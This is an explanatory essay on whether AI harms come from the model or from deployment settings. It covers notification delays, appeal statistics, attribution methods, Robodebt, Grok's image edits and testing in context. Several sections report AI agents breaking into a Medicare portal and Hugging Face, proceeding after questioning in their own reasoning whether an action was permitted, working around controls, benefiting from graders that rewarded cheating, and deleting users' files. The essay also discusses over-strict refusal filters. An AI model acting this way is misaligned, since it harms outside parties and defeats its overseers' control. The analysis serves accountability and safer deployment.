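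Outsiders know even less, because OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't give the number of people referred to the police over threats of violence. It does give the number of child-safety reports sent to the US clearing house, which was 126,597 in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. If OpenAI also published the number of police referrals and how many of them the police found useful, outsiders could at least tell whether its rule was closer to the broad one or the strict one.

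### Whom to tell, and how soon

A company can also notify someone other than the police. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes an earlier OpenAI statement that it directed suicidal users to helplines and, to protect their privacy, did not automatically refer them to the police. OpenAI may now alert a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's if it sees signs of acute distress. In April it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact. Wrongly alerting a parent usually does less damage than wrongly reporting someone to the police, so the threshold for alerting a parent can be lower. But a parent may be the wrong person to tell if the teenager fears them or plans to hurt them.

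Telling the user can be risky too. OpenAI aims to close an account as soon as it finds a serious violation, which alerts a would-be attacker. If the company also intends to call the police, it should normally do so first and ask whether closing the account would hinder them. Once the investigation ends, the reasons for keeping it secret no longer apply. The police examined Mark's account within weeks, but he waited about ten months to learn that they had read his messages.

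Sometimes the organisation itself has caused the harm and must tell the victim. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

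Both judgments can be right, because the breach and the delay did separate harm. The harm from the breach is whatever the agent saw, copied or changed, and better controls on the agent might have prevented it. The delay is responsible for whatever went wrong, or could have, because the government spent months unaware of the breach and so could not look for the weakness in its portal, check whether anyone else had used it or decide whether to warn patients.

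The delay can be the more serious of the two. Suppose the agent does no damage but gets in through a gap that criminals have a 10% chance of finding in any month. If the owner of the portal hears within a week and closes the gap at once, the chance that criminals find it first is about 2%. If the owner hears after three months, the chance is 27%. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so nearly all of that 27% comes from the late notice. But if the agent used a password that OpenAI cancelled the same day, waiting might add very little risk.

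The gap between June and September counts as late notice only from the date OpenAI's staff discovered the breach. Delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring, while delay afterwards suggests a poor notification rule. A company should record the discovery date so that it knows which of the two to fix.

Companies often have good reason not to go public on the first day, since early reports can be wrong and an announcement may attract attackers before anyone has closed the gap. These risks are a weak reason to delay privately telling the system's owner, who loses perhaps an afternoon if the report is mistaken. Under the cost formula for thresholds, even a modest suspicion justifies a call when a false alarm does so little harm and silence may do so much. The company can notify regulators once the main facts are clear, within any legal deadline, and patients once they can act on the news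 or there is a real chance that someone has seen their records.

### Appeals and what they reveal

Anyone wrongly flagged depends on an appeal to correct the mistake. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* follows the standard templates for these disclosures, which make companies easier to compare.

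Early in the pandemic, with many reviewers at home, YouTube let its software remove more videos without a human check, and accepted that it would take down some harmless ones. It removed about 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, roughly double the usual number. Users appealed against about 325,000 of these removals, and YouTube restored about half of those videos, up from about a quarter in the previous three months. The higher rate of successful appeals was good evidence that YouTube was making more mistakes.

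The figures are much less useful for estimating how many mistakes YouTube made. It reversed about 1.4% of all removals, which would be the true error rate only if every wronged user had appealed and won. If removals that nobody appealed were wrong half as often as those that were appealed, the error rate was about 25%. The published numbers are consistent with either rate.

Reversals understate errors. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. If a tenth of the wronged users appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the platform reverses 50 decisions, so its reversal rate is 0.5% while its error rate is 10%. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wronged person appeals and *s* the chance that such an appeal succeeds, the platform correctly reverses a share *eas* of its decisions.

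A company can therefore improve its figures by making appeals harder. If it hides the form or takes two months to reply, *a* falls. If it lets the same software reject the appeal, as Meta did with the Al-Shifa video, *s* probably falls. Mark lost both his appeals, so Google's treatment of him would look correct in any count of reversals.

The success rate among appeals can mislead in the other direction, because people who know they broke the rules may be less likely to appeal. A platform that restores half of the appealed posts is probably wrong about far fewer than half of the rest. The best remedy is to have independent reviewers check a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody challenged. Meta's precision figures come from such a sample, although its own staff or contractors may do the checking.

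An appeal could not have helped the people of Tumbler Ridge, because they did not know that OpenAI had decided not to call the police. Appeals reveal users whom a company wrongly punished, but almost never those it wrongly let go. To find the latter, a company has to sample the flags it dismissed and the users it banned without referring them to the police, and ask people outside the original team to judge those cases again.

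When an appeal succeeds, the company may need to do more than restore the account. By then it may have reported the person to the police, shared their details with other platforms or added them to a list of banned users. Each recipient can go on treating the person as a suspect. The company can correct this only if it recorded whom it told, so it should record every recipient from the first referral onward and send them all the correction.

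## Working out whether the model or the deployment caused a harm

An appeal may correct one mistake, but the organisation still has to work out what to change to avoid repeating it. The companies and agencies involved don't always give a reliable account of the cause. When Amazon's software matched members of Congress with arrest photographs, Amazon blamed the threshold. After the Jacksonville Beach arrest, the sheriff's office that runs Florida's face database blamed the arresting force. Both explanations had some merit, but Amazon and the sheriff's office each had a reason to look for the cause outside its own product.

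### Changing one thing at a time

An investigator can compare what happened with what would have happened if one part of the system had been different:

1. Describe the harm, including who suffered it, over what period, and what counts as one case. If a stricter setting would cause some other harm, such as missed thieves, count that separately.
2. List the settings in force at the time and who chose each of them.
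3. Keep the model and change one setting to a value that a real deployer might have chosen. Estimate the harm.
4. Put that setting back and swap the model for another one the deployer could have had. Estimate the harm again.
5. Estimate the harm with both changes.

The best estimates come from running the old cases again. A lender can easily do this with past loan applications, but it is much harder with an AI agent, which may take hundreds of steps on websites that have since changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases don't systematically record what an investigator would need. Reporting is voluntary, so companies usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. A draft EU code of practice asked for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but the EU had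 not explained how to do one when the paper appeared.

Suppose a chain of shops uses face recognition to spot banned shoplifters. With its old model and a loose threshold, it wrongly stops 100 customers a year. The table shows the wrongful stops it could expect under each combination of model and threshold.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 20 |
| New model | 30 | 10 |

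Making both changes avoids 90 wrongful stops. If the chain raises the threshold first, that avoids 80 and the new model avoids the other 10. If it buys the new model first, that avoids 70 and raising the threshold avoids the other 20. The security manager who chose the threshold and the buyer who chose the model could therefore each truthfully claim most of the credit.

They can both do so because the changes overlap. On the simplest reading of the table, either change alone would have avoided 60 of the 90 stops. Only changing the threshold would have avoided another 20, and only changing the model would have avoided the last 10. Whichever change comes first gets the credit for the 60.

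One way to settle the argument is to average each factor's share over the two orders. The threshold gets (80 + 20)/2, or 50, and the model gets (70 + 10)/2, or 40, which splits the 60 equally. Economists call this the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint effort. It would help two insurers who had to share a bill, but it is less useful to the shops. If they can afford only one change, they should compare 80 with 70 and look at what each change costs.

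The result also depends on which alternatives the actual system is compared with. Suppose the strict threshold would miss too many thieves for any shop to accept, and the strictest acceptable threshold gives 70 wrongful stops with the old model and 25 with the new one. Raising the threshold alone now avoids 30 stops, while changing the model alone still avoids 70. Averaging over the two orders of making these changes credits the threshold with 17.5 avoided stops and the model with 57.5. The model now looks like the main cause, even though the system and the harm it did haven't changed.

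The starting point also matters, because a chain that already used the old model with the strict threshold would gain only 10 by replacing the model. The undisclosed threshold in the Police National Database raised the same problem. A claim that one variable was decisive is hard to check, or even understand, unless the investigator states the alternatives they had in mind.

### Robodebt, which had no model

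Australia's Robodebt scheme contained no learned model, though it is often described as an AI scandal. From 2015 to 2019, the department now called Services Australia used software to look for people who had earned more than they declared while claiming benefits. The tax records showed what an employer had paid over a long period, often a year. The software spread that sum evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the department demanded money back.

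For example, a student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging her $26,000 over 26 fortnights makes it look as though she earned $1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she appears to owe $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits, or $5,850 in total, when she actually owes nothing.

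The government eventually agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

An investigator can't swap the model here, so they have to compare deployment settings. The department could have treated a mismatch only as a reason to get payslips from the employer, which it had the power to do and staff had often done before. The same software would have done the same sum, but the student would have received a query instead of a debt. Instead, the department made her responsible for disproving the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. It also went from challenging about 20,000 people a year to as many as 20,000 a week, too many for its staff to check each case in the old way.

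To fix Robodebt, the department had to use a better formula or stop treating the averaging formula's result as proof of a debt. This would be true even if the formula counted as the model, which would make Robodebt a model failure.

Robodebt is poor evidence that settings matter more than models, since there was no model to compare them with. But it is a useful warning to investigators, because a team that looked for a biased algorithm or checked the software's arithmetic could have found nothing wrong.

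### Grok's edited photographs

In early January 2026, strangers on the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok edited pictures of women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

The model was part of the cause because it complied with requests to edit women into revealing clothes. Rival chatbots were generally more reluctant, but Wired had reported in December that users were getting Google's and OpenAI's to put women in bikinis too. The deployment made the harm worse because Grok posted its edits publicly, often directly under the woman's own photograph, and any X user could request one for free. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. A few days later it said it had stopped the Grok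 account from editing real people into revealing clothes for any user, although reporters could still make such pictures with the separate Grok app.

It is pointless to ask what percentage of the harm each factor caused, as an example with invented figures shows. If users make 10,000 requests a day, Grok fulfils 80% of them and 500 people see each picture, multiplying these figures gives 4 million views a day.

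| Single change | Viewings a day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Only subscribers can ask, so requests fall to 2,000 | 800,000 | 80% |
| The model fulfils 8% of requests | 400,000 | 90% |
| Grok replies in private, so 10 people see each picture | 80,000 | 98% |

The reductions add up to 268%, so they can't be shares of a single total. Each change acts only on what the others have left, so the reduction from any of them looks large when it is applied first.

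Private replies do best in this table only because it counts viewings. If an investigator counts pictures instead, private replies make no difference and the more reluctant model helps most. Counting pictures is clearly better in cases involving sexual images of children, because making such a picture is itself a serious crime. It may also be better when a stalker wants a picture of a woman for himself.

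Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether xAI retrained the model or only added a filter or a line of standing instructions. X's second restriction came about two weeks after the problem became widely known, so a filter seems more likely. The difference matters to anyone who gets the same model some other way, because the filter may not come with it.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agent that broke into an Australian Medicare site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics site run by Services Australia, where it found a way to make the server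 carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

The model contributed to the breach because the agent broke in without being asked. OpenAI's settings also contributed. The company said the breach happened while it was training an internal model without the safeguards it puts on public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A flaw in the Medicare site, which anyone on the internet might have found, contributed as well. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that the breach exposed a series of gaps in Australia's cyber defences.

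Blocking internet access would very probably have prevented the breach, because an agent without it can't reach a Medicare site unless it first breaks out of its test environment. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The alternative is realistic, because OpenAI adopted it within months.

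Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also added monitoring so that staff can stop training when a model misuses the internet. Monitoring alone might have been too slow, because the agent seems to have got in within about an hour and some of the damage from a breach is done in the first few seconds.

It is much less clear whether another model would have behaved better with the same access. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the inquiry it had found no unauthorised access to government websites by its own models. But those models were doing other tasks under other settings, so this can't show that the model made the difference. To find out, OpenAI would have to give several models the same task and the same freedom on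 a copy of the site.

The evidence on the site's security is better because an accident provided a comparison. The same agent, with the same task and settings, failed at one Australian agency and succeeded at the next, so the strength of the target's defences mattered a good deal. When the inquiry asked whether a model could breach water or gas facilities, Jason Kwon of OpenAI similarly said the company didn't know, because it would depend on each facility's security controls.

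Still, repairing the Medicare site might only have moved the harm elsewhere. The agent went there after another site had kept it out, and it might have gone on to a third.

Each of the three changes could have prevented this breach, so assigning each cause a percentage would add little to the finding that all three were necessary. The late warning to the Australian government had a simpler cause. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and no property of the model explains the four-week delay.

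### When the model matters most

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents took actions nobody had authorised, most of them in May or June. Some agents got past access controls or used resources that the testers had not given them. Forlini describes at least two cases in which the model's written reasoning included the question of whether an action was ethical or permitted, and the model then took that action.

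These two cases are strong examples of harm caused by the model. The access was too broad, but a model that acted on its own doubts would have done no harm with it. The agent also didn't lack information or instructions from the deployer, since it had already identified the problem.

Training may explain why the models carried on. In one of the cases, an AI grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct even though the agent had bypassed a website's controls to get them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argues that such graders probably rewarded successful cheating in OpenAI's earlier training runs, which would make later cheating more likely. If he is right, every deployer receives a model that already has this fault.

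OpenAI's largest incident of this kind came in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* blames a failure of safeguards, because the model was in a test setup with limited protections. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security. The two diagnoses are compatible, and the break-in may be like the 60 wrongful stops in the shops, which either change would have avoided.

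But OpenAI's conclusion is more useful for anyone planning ahead. Safeguards around a very capable agent are less dependable than a threshold in a face search because the agent, unlike a face-matching algorithm, may look for a way around whatever is blocking its task. OpenAI acknowledged that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing. Deployers can therefore rely less on settings to contain a model that behaves worse.

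A lack of safeguards in a test environment can't explain misbehaviour by a model that is already on sale. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records reports that one of OpenAI's released models deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it needs checking against the original reports. If it is accurate, the users could have limited the damage by keeping backups or withholding permission to delete, but they reasonably expected the agent not to destroy their work.

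OpenAI has tried something close to the comparison in the shop example. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which a model had earlier misbehaved, and that the new controls caught far more of the bad actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had also changed the model's training to help it remember instructions during long tasks. A before-and-after comparison would combine the effects of the new controls and the new training, like comparing the 100 wrongful stops with the 10. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would also have to run the old model with the new controls and the new model with the old ones.

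The number of runs also makes the cause of a harm harder to work out. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. A model that does something dangerous once in 100 million runs will do it about 20 times in 2 billion, and hardly any test before deployment would catch it. The developer could call this model remarkably well behaved, but would still need to choose settings on the assumption that it will sometimes misbehave.

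The case for looking at the model is strongest when the model is openly released. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can no longer ban a user, raise a threshold, read a log or call the police. Users can remove any filter that came with the model and can often train away its refusals. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid most of the safety training in Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

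In the shop example, this is like letting every customer choose the threshold. People who mean harm will choose the loose one, so the strict column of the table doesn't apply to them. The developer can reduce the harm only by releasing a different model, such as one trained without dangerous material, so that users have less to recover.

If an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back a second one may prevent very little harm, so the first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability has much more influence than the tenth. Most people who download a model mean no harm. For a user such as a hospital running one on its own machines, the choice of settings matters as much as it would with any other model.

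### Whether every harm is a deployment harm

If the decision to use a model at all counts as a deployment setting, every harm is a deployment harm and the claim that settings matter is trivially true.

In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) reasonably argues that regulators should pay more attention to the organisations that deploy AI. But he also cites a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, and says this was not a technical failure, because the tool had inherited its bias from past hiring decisions and the employer had used it without meaningful oversight.

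The procedure gives a different answer. If the employer keeps the tool and interviews the top 30 candidates instead of the top 20, a few more of these women get an interview, but the tool still ranks them below equally good candidates. A careful recruiter might still choose some of them. A model trained to ignore the name of the college would remove this reason for ranking them lower, although it could still learn the same bias from other details in a CV. The bias is in the model, wherever it came from. The employer's lack of oversight is a second cause, and it explains why nobody noticed.

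The investigator should consider only settings under which the system still does its job, or the claim becomes empty. For the shops, that might mean finding at least 80% of the banned shoplifters who come in. The investigator should set this minimum before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that gives the preferred answer. If some acceptable setting would have avoided most of the harm, the settings were an important cause. If no acceptable setting would have done so but another available model would have, the model was the main cause.

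Sometimes neither a different model nor a different threshold would have prevented the harm. For example, there may be no model on the market that can identify future killers from their conversations, at any threshold, without also flagging hundreds of harmless people. The deployer then has to weigh the harm against the benefits and decide whether to do the job this way at all. That is also a deployment decision, but it doesn't help anyone run the system better.

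One could also blame the model for every harm by comparing it with a flawless model, which would never have matched Robert Williams with a thief or broken into a Medicare site. Limiting the comparison to models that were available to the deployer prevents this.

### Whether the argument lets developers off

If harm depends on deployment settings, a developer can sell a poor model and blame its customers for using it badly.

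In two of the cases above, blaming the deployment instead of the model would still leave the same company responsible. OpenAI chose the settings under which its agent reached the Medicare site, and xAI owned the network on which Grok posted its pictures.

When the developer and the deployer are different parties, it helps to distinguish three questions that people often confuse: who caused a harm, who could have prevented it most easily, and who is to blame. A family that leaves its front door unlocked could easily have prevented a burglary by locking it, but the burglar is still to blame.

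The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often make the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for it, because that party then has a reason to act. Suppose raising the threshold costs the shops $10,000 a year in extra thefts, while the new model costs $500,000. Raising the threshold would avoid 80 wrongful stops at $125 each, and the new model would avoid 70 at about $7,100 each. The shops should raise the threshold first, after which the new model would avoid only 10 more stops, at $50,000 each.

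The developer may still have behaved badly. It may have known that the old model made far more mistakes with some groups of customers and kept quiet, or shipped it with the loose threshold as the default. The developer would then deserve much of the blame, even though the shops could have prevented the harm most easily. Similarly, police chiefs chose the threshold that let Cognitec's errors through, but that doesn't excuse a supplier for selling an algorithm that makes far more errors for Black women than for White men.

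In the Medicare case, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply depends on whether one considers only Services Australia's site or every site the agent could have attacked. Services Australia could perhaps have repaired its site in an afternoon if it had known about the flaw. But the agent could have attacked any weak site in the world, and repairing them all would cost an enormous amount. OpenAI could protect all of them by cutting off internet access in its own tests. This would make some of its research slower or less realistic, but it would almost certainly be cheaper overall.

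Blame depends largely on what people knew and what they could reasonably have been expected to do. OpenAI says the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in emerged in its research environment in May, before the Medicare breach. It also admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If staff had noticed such signals by 19 June and left the agents' internet access in place, the company is much more to blame than if nobody had noticed them.

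Legal responsibility is a separate question. At the end of September, the Australian government wanted to bring criminal charges over the breach if it could, but had not yet worked out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Criminal offences usually require somebody to have intended the act or been reckless about it. In this case, no person set out to get into the server, and a court cannot punish the software that did.

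## Testing the system as it will be run

Investigators usually look for the cause of a harm after it has happened. An organisation can make many of the same comparisons before launch by testing the model together with the threshold, list, staff and rules it plans to use. Most safety tests are *model-centric evaluations*, which measure a model's outputs or abilities and leave out the settings under which it will run.

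A typical benchmark puts thousands of questions to a chatbot and counts the right answers. The score helps a buyer choose between two chatbots, but it doesn't show what happens after a wrong answer. That depends on how the chatbot is used. An employee may check every answer against the file or paste it straight into a letter to a client. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) similarly complain that figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely come with any account of the users or tasks that the errors affect.

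### What 791 measures look at

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures that computing researchers have proposed for judging AI systems on qualities such as fairness, transparency and privacy. They searched two large libraries of computing papers for work published between January 2017 and August 2023, followed up citations and asked three experts for more papers. After screening, they kept 257 papers containing 791 measures and recorded which part of a system each measure assesses.

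| Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between users and the output | 25.4% |
| Data | 16.2% |

One measure can assess several parts of a system, so the four shares add up to about 142%. It is a coincidence that the first two add up to almost 100%. Few measures assessed a full system, and most of those concerned energy use or carbon emissions.

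A measure of the output can still reflect a deployer's choices. For example, the ratio of loan approvals between two groups changes whenever the lender moves its threshold. So these shares don't prove that researchers ignored settings. Other findings from the review are more worrying. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for judging the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set it. No paper explained how its measure could support long-term monitoring. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later suffered.

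The review covers proposals in computing papers, mostly from before chatbots were in wide use, and it leaves out robots. Two researchers independently classified the first 100 measures, but the lead author classified most of the rest. The count of 791 measures also doesn't show which ones organisations use.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that testers often can't judge safety from the model alone. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about people who misuse chatbots. The argument has four premises:

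1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside it. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the malicious part is the web page it links to.
2. The model doesn't know those facts if the user withholds them.
3. The model can then prevent the harmful use only by also refusing harmless requests that look the same, such as requests for marketing emails.
4. Refusing all of them usually costs too much.

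Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. The defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message. They add that a company can catch bad users more easily by looking back over hundreds of requests from an account than by judging each one as it arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers refuse all nude images anyway, and they think this is a worthwhile trade-off. The fourth premise is therefore a judgement about trade-offs, much like the one a platform makes when it sets a threshold for removing posts, and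 it can favour either side.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His claim is about where to act, while the essay's central claim is about what anyone can learn from the model alone. Both can be true, because a developer may sensibly train a model to refuse to write ransomware even though nobody can work out from those refusals what the model will do once a company connects it to a payment system. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse isn't useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

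Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gives each side some support. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 without its safeguards is as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The safety of the public product therefore depended heavily on filters that Anthropic could change. But the filters were so strict at first that the question "What is protein?" set them off, the kind of mistake we would expect if the third premise is true.

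How well the premises hold depends on the kind of model. For a narrow classifier, such as a face-matching algorithm or a credit score, the first premise holds completely, because a score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold and acts on the result. The second and third hardly matter, because a police force has no reason to hide its purpose from the software, and the software has no requests to refuse. For these classifiers, the conclusion that one can't assess the model alone is too strong. A laboratory that runs a face-matching algorithm at every plausible threshold learns most of what a police force needs to know about the algorithm's errors on similar pictures, and one algorithm can be better than another at all of those thresholds.

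Snover's 2026 blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a classifier that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable the model is, the system lets it do nothing else. This limits the kind of harm the system can do, but not how bad that harm is. A system that can output only "match" or "no match" can still lead to a man being jailed if officers arrest people based on its output. Snover similarly says that the stakes of the application change the risk.

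For general-purpose models, all four premises hold for ambiguous requests such as drafting an email. A developer can weaken the second premise by checking who the user is, as OpenAI does for security workers, but that is itself a deployment choice. The argument fails for agents that do harm without anyone asking them to. The OpenAI agents that questioned in writing whether an action was permitted, and then took it, did not lack context. The argument also fails when the model can't do the harm, because what the user is hiding then makes no difference.

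### The same instructions given to three chatbots

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer a more general argument and an experiment. They imagine two hospitals that use the same chatbot. One passes doctors' questions straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems respond differently to a question about a drug interaction, and no test of the model alone could reveal the difference.

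They write this as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*). The behaviour *B* depends on the model *M*, on the scaffolding *S* around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and on the context *C*, which includes the users, the task and the oversight. Knowing *M* is enough to predict *B* only if *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference. This is correct, but tests of *M* can still be useful. When *S* is a single threshold, a tester can try every value. If a model fails at a task under every scaffold anyone tries, that is also useful evidence about the scaffolds no one has tried.

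The researchers tested three models under four sets of instructions and collected 180 transcripts. One set made the model a plain chatbot, one had it ask for clarification first, one had it propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to help users check its answers. Two outside coders, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities, including how well the answer helped the user verify it, for example by stating its assumptions.

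Claude Opus 4.7's average verification score rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2 when it was given the instructions about checking. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama 4 Scout's score changed little and was highest when it was a plain chatbot. A company that copied the instructions to GPT-4o because they worked with Claude would have seen no measurable improvement.

The effect of the instructions depended on the model, so the experiment doesn't show that settings matter more than models, and a deployer has to test the combination of model and instructions it will use. The evidence is also narrower than the paper's title. The successful instructions asked for roughly what the coders were scoring, so part of the finding is that Claude followed them and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did not. With about 15 transcripts for each combination, the test could have missed a modest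 effect. The researchers varied the instructions in a test, not in live use, and did not measure whether users caught more mistakes.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 well-known evaluations and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. They argue that the clicks and completed tasks companies measure in live products show whether a product serves the company's goals, but not whether a user could have spotted a wrong answer. A company could measure this fairly easily by planting known errors in a trial and counting how many users notice them.

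### Proposals for testing in context

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to test whole systems. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) suggest first asking the people affected what matters to them, then turning their answers into things an evaluator can observe. They imagine a rail company that uses AI to rank applicants for jobs controlling trains. Managers might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework. The ranking might also sway recruiters by putting some applications at the top of the pile, and a test of the model's accuracy would not detect this influence.

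Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that plans to have large panels of people use commercial AI products for realistic tasks and describe what they did with the results, including when they gave up. FRAME would then turn these accounts into indicators that organisations can compare. Its members were still developing both parts when the paper appeared.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, want evaluators to test the policy that decides when a system answers by itself, looks something up, calls a larger model or passes the case to a person. They show that a summary figure such as value per dollar spent can easily mislead. In their example, a correct answer is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request, and another completes 90% at 10 cents. Most operators would want the second, because it makes a net gain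 of 80 cents per request and the first makes only 19 cents, even though the first yields $20 of value per dollar spent and the second $9. Abbas and colleagues leave severe harms out of this calculation and set a fixed limit on each, so that savings elsewhere can't offset them.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, splits the expected loss from a system's failures into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm.

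Suppose an AI agent wrongly approves 1 in 100 refund requests, staff who check its decisions stop nine out of ten of these, and each one that gets through costs $500. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $500, or 50 cents per request. If the staff are tired and stop only half of the bad refunds, the loss rises to $2.50, although the model's error rate is the same. A test of the model alone measures only that error rate. As Srivastava notes, the formula leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, such as when a system works as intended for someone misusing it.

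He would also label every piece of evidence with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of what the result depends on. A change to the system would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. He says that none of this has been validated empirically yet, and his worked example uses invented data.

Organisations have tried some parts of this approach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which the nonprofit evaluator assessed the risks from AI agents as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used them internally. Police forces have sent volunteers past live cameras, and Nextdoor ran randomised trials of its filter on real users. The complete frameworks are still proposals, so there is no evidence yet that adopting one reduces harm.

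### A test procedure

A deployer can combine the parts of a testing framework that people have already tried, without waiting for a complete one. It should start by recording the configuration, including the model version, the threshold, the list, the image quality, the number of reviewers, and the rules for keeping records and escalating cases. For a chatbot or an agent, it should also record the standing instructions, filters, tools and permissions.

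Even testers at a leading AI company have made serious mistakes in recording how their tests were configured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first looked for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that also had access. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. With an accurate record of which tests could reach the internet, Anthropic could have checked those tests directly.

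The next step is to run the model on cases with known answers, at several thresholds and list lengths. This takes little computing, because the tester can save every comparison's score once and then count the errors for any threshold or any part of the list. Finding enough cases is harder. If a test of *n* searches produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that wrong matches occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 searches, a force needs about 3,000 searches with no wrong matches, and as many again for each group it wants to compare. Repeated searches for the same few volunteers count for less. The pictures should be as poor as the ones officers will use.

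The deployer should then rehearse with the staff who will do the job, at the pace they will have to keep up. Suppose the planned settings will produce 400 flags a day and a careful check takes five minutes. Checking every flag carefully would take about 33 hours a day. Two reviewers working eight hours each would have only 2.4 minutes per flag, so the rehearsal should allow no more than that. A rehearsal with 50 flags wouldn't show how well the reviewers handle the real workload. If they miss too many planted errors at the real pace, the deployer can hire more reviewers or raise the flagging threshold.

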